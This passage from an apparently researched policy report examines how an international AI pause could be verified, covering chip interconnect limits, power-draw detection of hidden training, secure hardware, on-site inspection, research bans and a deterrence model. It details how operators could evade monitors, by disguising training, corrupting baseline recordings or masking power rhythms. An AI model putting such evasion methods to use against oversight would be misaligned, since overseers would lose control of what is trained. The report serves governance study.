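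Inspectors could enforce the limit with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading any code. But a limit low enough to prevent joint training might allow only text, because images and video need far more data.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips would also do little to stop one group from training a model by itself. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 310 years to match the largest training runs so far, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months, and its 10²³ FLOP limit for further training of an existing model in just over three weeks. Slow connections would therefore be much better at preventing a new frontier model than at enforcing MIRI's rules.

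Low-communication training weakens the method further. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally combines its results with the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way across several continents, over ordinary internet connections. A model that size takes up 20 gigabytes, which would pass through our limit of 1 megabyte per second in under six hours, so the groups could combine their results once a day. They could not do the same with a trillion weights unless they compressed the data heavily, so the limit would fail first for smaller models.

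### Recognising training from its power use

Training and inference also draw power in different patterns, and several teams tested in 2026 whether a monitor could tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their program identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the program. Against the hardest disguises that were new to the program, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The program also misclassified about 3 percent of permitted runs as training.

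An operator who controls the software could report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. From five seconds of measurements, they separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to their program. They recognised training mainly by the brief drop in power when the chip updates the weights.

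The most successful disguise tested mixed ordinary answers with small updates to a few added weights. A program that had not seen this disguise before caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises tested also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A government with plenty of chips might accept the slowdown, but it would need more chips or more time and would run a greater risk of getting caught.

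*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested another approach. Inspectors use temporary access to the code to confirm that a chip is doing permitted work, and record its power use. Afterwards they monitor only the power and investigate if it stops matching the recording, so they don't have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary answers, with a typical delay of three seconds.

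The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would have to concentrate on large groups of chips that raised alarms together. The original recording used to set the alarm's sensitivity is also vulnerable to tampering. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to it, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and raised no alarm on permitted work. It still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working.

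Operators may not accept a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single power meter for a whole data centre. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, their method detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

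An operator could hide the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do between pauses. The most effective version of this method escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day's monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small test with real training, the method nearly doubled the compute needed to reach a given result. These figures are promising, but the simulated training run used 90 percent of the site's AI power. A run that used only a small part of a very large site would be harder to detect, and permitted work with a regular rhythm could cause false alarms.

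Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder still, because the energy that a chip uses per operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, their format and its voltage. An operator could do the declared work unusually efficiently and spend the energy saved on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how many operations could escape notice:

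hidden operations ≤ (*D* × *s* + *u*) ÷ *e*.

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *s* is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy use of each one, *u* is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, and *e* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Measurements from an older Nvidia chip, the A100, showed that in the worst case a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. Re-running the declared work and imposing other strict conditions reduced the figure to 5.9 percent. If H100s behaved similarly, hidden work at a site with 100,000 of them could still reach almost 190 times MIRI's limit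 over a year. Power meters are useful for deciding where to look, but they cannot show that a site has declared all its work.

### Secure processors and protected execution

A more ambitious plan, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would seal each AI chip in a box with a second, secure processor. The secure processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. It could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Opening the box would disable the chip. Governments could later change the rules by updating the software, without replacing the chips.

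In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEGs in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEGs among ideas without a working prototype. For meters built into the chips themselves, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them.

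Both governments would also have to trust the secure processor. A hostile manufacturer or intelligence agency could plant a flaw in it that is nearly impossible to find and that nobody could fix after installation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single method of checking a processor is good enough against such an opponent, so they designed their device to work without a secure processor.

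Some AI chips, including the H100, already have a simpler protection called a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter it. The chip can sign a statement of which software it is running, using the secret key that also proves its identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a company could use this to prove facts about its work to a regulator without showing its code or data. It might prove, for example, that it had run only approved software, or that a model had achieved a certain score on a safety test.

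Companies already use trusted execution to protect their data from the cloud provider whose machines they rent. Under a treaty, it would have to work against the chips' owner, which could be a government. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors. Ansari also reports that current AI chips could not yet protect work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

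Shavit agrees that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but says most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. Random inspections could therefore make up for imperfect security. Ansari makes a similar case for seals that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, since no seal can make tampering impossible. Detecting tampering seems a more realistic aim than building an unbreakable chip, but it means secure hardware would reduce the need for inspections without ending it.

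### Inspectors who stay

Governments that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to rely on human inspectors. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. The draft by Scher and colleagues also starts with inspectors, but would give them less to do as secure chips became available.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the strongest case for this approach, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read the code, internal messages and records of what the chips were doing, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records for suspicious activity. Most of the information already exists, because companies keep detailed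 logs of their experiments.

Checking what the chips are used for would let inspectors enforce rules they couldn't enforce by metering power, such as a ban on letting AI conduct AI research by itself. A company could still keep a secret project out of its logs, but it would need the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might tell an inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends interviews and whistleblower protections partly because governments could introduce both with little preparation.

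Whole-lab inspection would also expose almost everything a company wants to hide. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets are poorly protected anyway, since employees change jobs and rival governments can bribe staff or hack computers. That may be true of many commercial methods, but a government that suspects a rival of stealing some of its secrets may still refuse to hand over the rest, particularly if the same company works for its army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a compromise in which inspectors live at the site and have restricted contact with home, so that they could report whether the rules were being followed without revealing how the models worked.

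### How ready the methods are

The table rates each method against a government that is trying to cheat, which is a harder test than monitoring a cooperative company.

| Method | What inspectors need | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Control of the power supply | Chips hidden elsewhere | Usable now |
| Permanent inspectors | Access to staff, code and logs | A secret project kept out of the logs | Usable now |
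| Limits on data flow | Control of cables and network equipment | Low-communication training; small models | Equipment usable now; no full-scale trial |
| Power monitoring | Their own sensors and a trustworthy recording of permitted work | Disguised training; a corrupted recording | Prototype |
| Compute accounting | Complete records and a facility both sides trust | Forged records; unverifiable work | Research |
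| FlexHEGs | A sealed secure processor beside each chip | Flaws planted during manufacture | Research |
| Trusted execution | Secure chips and protected keys | Physical attack by the owner | On sale for ordinary security; research for a treaty |

Governments could combine these methods so that each covers another's weaknesses. For example, an operator might slow down a training run to disguise its power use, but would then have to account for the extra chip-hours.

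### When training looks like inference

Most of these checks rely on a distinction between training and inference that has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computation. One group of chips could generate attempts continuously while a much smaller group updated the weights.

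The 2026 tests of power monitoring might not catch the larger group, because those chips only write attempts and never update the weights. Kimpson counted a five-second period as training only if the chip completed an update, and Gargiulo and Kulp's method also depended heavily on detecting the update. The chips' network traffic would look harmless too, because the attempts are text. The chips would periodically need the updated weights. Sending all trillion of them would run into the limit on data flow, but a small set of changes might get through.

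A company could even collect training data through its ordinary service, by saving the answers that its model gives to paying customers and later training on the best ones. Serving customers would be permitted, so inspectors would have to find the much smaller training run that followed.

A treaty therefore has to specify which operations count towards its limit. Suppose nine-tenths of the computing in a reinforcement learning run goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. If the treaty counted only the operations that update the weights, a company could do a run ten times as large as the limit. If it also counted the attempts, inspectors would need to know why the model had generated each piece of text, which they could not learn by measuring power use.

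Developers can also get better results without changing the weights, by letting a model work longer on each problem. Ansari cites research that lists this among four loopholes in limits on training compute. The others are further training that stays below the limit, transferring a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, and enlarging a model after its initial training. MIRI's separate limit on post-training narrows the further-training loophole, but a limit on training cannot stop a company from using more compute for each answer.

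*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that limits may have to cover post-training and inference as well. AI Frontiers would let inspectors restrict how much compute a company's own AI agents use and how long they work unsupervised. Inspectors could apply such rules without banning ordinary services, but they would have to distinguish customers' requests from those of the company's own researchers, and know what the researchers were trying to build.

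## Better algorithms and the limits of monitoring chips

Even if inspectors knew what every chip was doing, a fixed limit on compute would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today after two years, and one of about 240 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five.

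### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about two to six a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range but cites the same study, so it adds no independent support.

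Some newer estimates are close to this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes post-training, though part of the calculation relies on only two families of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models, which is a related but different quantity.

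Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds yearly improvements from 2 to 400 times, with a median around 10, though it calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent yearly rate at 16 to 60 times and expects about 20 times for the following year. This rate measures how quickly developers match an ability that somebody else already has, so it matters for keeping existing abilities out of small laboratories but is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

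Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Its author, who worked on two of the studies' estimates, says his guess might change from one day to the next. The table shows how much depends on this figure. The largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

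| Yearly improvement | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years | After five years | Time until it matches the largest run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 32 × 10²⁴ | 9 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 243 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 100 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years |
| 50 times | 2,500 × 10²⁴ | 300 million × 10²⁴ | 1.6 years |

The high rates are hard to believe over long periods. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different.

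### Gains that depend on large computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the improvement had come from. They removed recent innovations one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. The 2024 study had implied a total reduction by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

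They then trained transformers, the design most current language models use, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended the trend to the size of modern runs, they could attribute most of the gains to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

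If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from an old invention that helped more as companies bought more chips, rather than from a stream of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. A ban that stopped training runs from growing would therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes its limit. The finding is even more reassuring about small computers, where algorithms improved less than a hundredfold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

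A cautious negotiator could fairly refuse to set a treaty limit on this evidence alone. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about modern runs extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI credits with much of the progress. One such improvement is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's answers. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. A ban that left today's models in service would leave many models available to distill from, although a distilled model does not normally surpass the original.

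### Lower limits, a deadline or a ban on research

Governments could keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, in four years a single H100 could match a run at today's limit by running for a year. In under ten years, it could match the largest run so far. A good gaming card is several times slower, so it would reach these points a year or two later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible by the time one such card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

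Governments could instead accept that the ban only buys time. Under the threefold to tenfold estimates, a legal run would match today's largest one in roughly three to six years. Today's largest runs have not produced a superintelligence, so the real deadline is later, though nobody knows by how much. That could be enough time for a plan with a target date, but not for MIRI's halt, which might have to last decades.

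That leaves restricting the research itself. The limits on chips probably wouldn't do this on their own, because researchers would still have enough compute for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and a quarter took almost no compute.

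Those figures come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and often the compute-intensive work of confirming that an idea still helps in a large model. The compute used for a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. A researcher with eight chips might find a good idea but be unable to confirm that it helps in a large model.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for restricting research. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone delivered about two years' worth of improvement. The second is that someone might find a different way of building AI that needs far less compute, which would make the treaty's numerical limits nearly useless.

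### What the restrictions would cover

Under MIRI's draft, governments would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also prohibit work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips, since both would make cheating harder to detect. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling would stay legal. An international office would decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which is banned outright. States could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research.

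*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance with such restrictions and considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups acting on their own.

Scher relies mostly on people to detect secret projects. Researchers and officials would sit for interviews, as staff at chemical plants already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies would watch for suspicious hiring and chip rentals, and an international judge might approve searches. Scher also includes lie detectors, although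 scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

AI companies would have to declare themselves and accept much closer supervision. An AI system would read their code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. Auditors could work on site, and researchers would register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared work does not explain.

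Monitoring chips would be of limited help in catching tests of banned algorithms. Power use can suggest that a chip is training something, but not whether the purpose is to test a banned algorithm. Scher is more hopeful about inspecting the code of permitted training runs for undeclared methods. A secret team might develop a new algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want a large data centre to make full use of it. If every large data centre checked for unfamiliar methods, the team could not use one.

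Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He thinks a cluster of eight H100s is effectively undetectable. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but many of the technical methods need years of work.

He nevertheless expects a legal ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative. In *Why a research ban*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies.

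If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to research effort, a threefold improvement would take ten years instead of one at 10 percent of the effort. That would keep the compute limit effective for a long time. But the people who continued might be unusually able, and a law does not deter scientists whose own government has ordered them to break it. There is no data behind these guesses, because no country has tried to outlaw the main work of an industry this size.

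### When AI does the research

Interviews and registers are practical only if there are few people to track. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical. About 70,000 people attended the top AI conferences. Intelligence agencies could track a good share of a group that size, and would probably notice if its best-known members disappeared from public view to work in a government laboratory.

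This advantage may not last, because the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. Scher wrote in 2026 that people were still important to this work, but he expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He thinks that by the time an agreement took effect, AI would probably do a substantial share of the research and perhaps all of it. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research.

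The number of skilled people would then no longer limit how much research a secret project could do. A government that had stolen or downloaded such a model could run many copies of it, without the risk that human researchers would resign, talk about the project or defect. It would not need many chips. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which would just fit into the memory of sixteen H100s. Nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

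At a declared site, the same change could make inspection easier. An AI system's prompts and outputs pass through computers that can record them, unlike conversations between human researchers, and monitoring a machine raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Scher suggests scanning this text for banned research, or allowing chips to run only approved models. He also suggests keeping future models bad at research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of their training data, though this would not affect the capable models that already exist.

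A secret AI team would still have to test its ideas. If the best ones show their value only in large training runs, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests, the team could not make much progress with a few hidden chips. Epoch AI leans towards the view that a shortage of compute would hold back even fully automated research, but it is very unsure. Much of the case for a lasting ban now depends on whether AI progress requires large amounts of compute, which remains uncertain.

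### Academic freedom and vague rules

Many researchers would oppose such a ban even if it worked. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that governments worried about security may overreact with publication blackouts and travel restrictions on AI researchers. MIRI's draft would prohibit some publication and even some teaching. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is necessary in this case.

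In the United States, the First Amendment could block restrictions on training algorithms. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably protects these algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights. The paper's main precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the question.

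In the United States, banning publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Extinction is irreparable, but a judge may not find the threat immediate when experts disagree about whether it exists. The Chinese government would face no comparable obstacle, and might reasonably question whether the United States could keep its side of the agreement.

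The American government could avoid part of this problem by withdrawing research funding before it tried to censor anyone. It might also ban certain experiments but leave people free to write about them, which would be easier to defend in court. But papers would still spread the ideas the ban was meant to contain.

It is also hard to decide which research to ban. A method that lets developers train an X-ray-reading model with less computing power may do the same for a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to behave, grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots far more useful. A strict official might have banned it, even though a halt is supposed to give safety researchers time to work. MIRI proposes an office to interpret and revise the rules. Advance registration would at least let scientists learn whether a project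 was legal before they started it, but officials would have to guess what the project might lead to.

As Scher acknowledges, governments could also abuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. But inspectors of AI research would read people's notes and messages, whereas chemical weapons inspectors look at tanks and pipes, so independent courts and narrow definitions would matter much more.

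Secrecy also makes verification harder. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Under a worldwide ban, journals everywhere would stop publishing the restricted research, so a halt in publication would no longer reveal a secret project.

### What happened with other dangerous research

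The United States tried to control encryption software by treating it as a weapon under export rules. *Restricting dangerous research* describes a law professor, Peter Junger, who could not have admitted foreign students to a course that covered it. The government dropped most of these restrictions in 2000. This is an uncomfortable precedent for controlling AI algorithms because, like them, encryption programs are easy to copy and run on ordinary computers.

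Biologists had more success in 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. These ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious microbes. The scientists wrote the rules themselves and could carry on with most of their work, whereas MIRI would be asking AI researchers to give up the central aim of their field. The Asilomar guidelines also did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

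MIRI's draft relies most on the precedent of nuclear secrecy. That secrecy began with physicists withholding their own results, including a 1940 measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity, as Mark and Scher recount. After the war, American law made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. According to *Article VIII*, they might have done so in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

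The rule did not keep the knowledge contained. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb, and in the 1960s a few young physicists without access to any secrets managed to design a bomb when an American weapons laboratory asked them to try. Nuclear weapons stayed rare mainly because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant. For now, the need for chips limits AI in a similar way. But each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips a violator needs, whereas no one has found a way to make a bomb with a thousandth of the uranium. Restrictions on research would therefore do the most good if they began while dangerous AI still needed more chips than anyone could easily hide.

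## Whether inspection can deter cheating, and for how long

Inspectors will miss some violations, whatever mix of chip counts, power meters and interviews a treaty gives them. Verification is still adequate to sustain an agreement if detection is likely enough, and would come early enough, that governments expect to lose by cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains *B*, compared with keeping the agreement, if it cheats and nobody notices in time. If the others do notice in time, their response leaves it worse off than compliance would have, by *L*. With a detection probability of *p*, the average gain from cheating is

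(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero or below, which requires

*p* ≥ *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

To deter a government from cheating when the gain from success is 3 times the penalty for being caught, inspectors need a 75 percent chance of catching it. They need 90 percent if the gain is 9 times the penalty, and 99 percent if it is 99 times. Nuclear inspectors aim for 90 to 95 percent with the most sensitive material, which would deter a government until the gain reached 9 to 19 times the penalty. People who think the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting control of the world put the gain far above that.

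A heavier penalty can make up for a bigger prize. With a prize of 9, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 brings the chance of detection needed to deter cheating back down to 75 percent. But this works only if the other governments would really impose the penalty.

Detection counts only if it comes within the response window, which is the time the other parties have to act on a breakout before it gives a decisive lead. A breakout is an open or secret return to prohibited development. Suppose inspectors would take 12 months on average to discover a secret project, with a constant chance of discovery over time. They would have a 63 percent chance of finding it within 12 months, 39 percent within six and 22 percent within three. If the response window shrinks, inspectors who were fast enough in the first year of an agreement could be too slow in the third.

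The formula assumes that a head of government knows the odds of being caught and weighs them carefully. A leader who wrongly believes that the country's engineers can fool the inspectors may cheat anyway.

### What a rival learns by looking

More inspection does not always help, and governments seldom agree to as much as the formula requires. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection itself is the obstacle, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and a country can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it.

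In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm itself and another wants to check. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much about that state's defences that the second would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Sometimes no deal is possible because no level of inspection meets both requirements. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

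In the model, the obstacle to a deal is the other information that inspectors see. If they learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is consistent with the formula, because *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*) is below 1 whenever a cheater loses something by being detected.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never got the assurance they wanted, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had also worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was.

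Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was still weaker. The powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's third case is the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in all three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases, and a government that doesn't want arms control can cite spying as an excuse. Even so, Iraq's behaviour is hard to explain without something like their account.

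### The secrets in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the prohibited activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are nearby. They compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors could verify a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for weapons by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to verify a ban on turning the material into bombs.

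A large data centre is as easy to find as a nuclear plant, but prohibited training looks much like permitted work. The same building may also hold commercial and military secrets. An inspector with free access could learn how a company trains its models and which government agencies use them. A dishonest inspector might copy the weights. Detailed plans of the power supply would help anyone who wanted to bomb the data centre.

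Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They developed the idea in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how dual-use technologies affect cooperation. Armies and businesses use nearly identical AI, and both use it throughout their operations, so inspectors could not verify limits on military AI without exposing much unrelated information. They consider this barrier insurmountable whatever the political conditions. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

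This argument is stronger against a treaty on military AI than against a ban on frontier development. If all training above a limit is illegal, inspectors don't need to know whether a model is meant for civilian or military use. They still have to look inside buildings that serve both, so that part of the difficulty remains.

How much inspection would reveal about a country's AI work depends on what the treaty prohibits. A government could let inspectors count chips and meter power without revealing much about how its models work. A ban on research into better algorithms would probably require inspectors to read researchers' code and messages, which would reveal nearly everything. Negotiators could leave research out to make the treaty easier to sign, but a limit on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improved.

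China and the United States would also fear different things from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms than for one whose government keeps most of its affairs secret. By that reasoning, China has more to hide in general. But American companies have more valuable AI secrets, so the United States has more to lose if an inspector steals them.

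### Why the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause between two countries could last if both had to want it at every stage. Gan starts with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, picking up knowledge the leader has developed, and it has more to pick up when the gap is wider.

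If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and must rely on its own, slower research. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original lead. In a simple version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

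Now suppose both countries pause work on making AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A country that broke the agreement after two years would start from the same capability as on the first day but with 16 times the compute, so its own research would go four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

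So the visible gap is a poor guide to how much time the leader has to respond. Gan notes that American officials working on START in 1989 made a related distinction between gathering evidence of cheating, judging whether it mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out when the governments would give up on the agreement. For each country, mutual compliance is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other country breaks out 0.6. If one country detects a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in an open race.

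In terms of the detection formula, *B* is 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and *L* is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0). Inspectors need only

0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32 percent

to deter cheating. If they would make *m* discoveries a month on average, their chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Setting this equal to 32 percent gives

*m* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 that it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that level, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months after the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

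| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries a month needed for deterrence | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

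A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 5 percent on the first day would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, this would cost each country 6.7, more than four times what the agreement is worth. Deterrence might be enough for most treaties, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, few people would be comfortable with a 68 percent chance that cheating succeeds.

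### What changes the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
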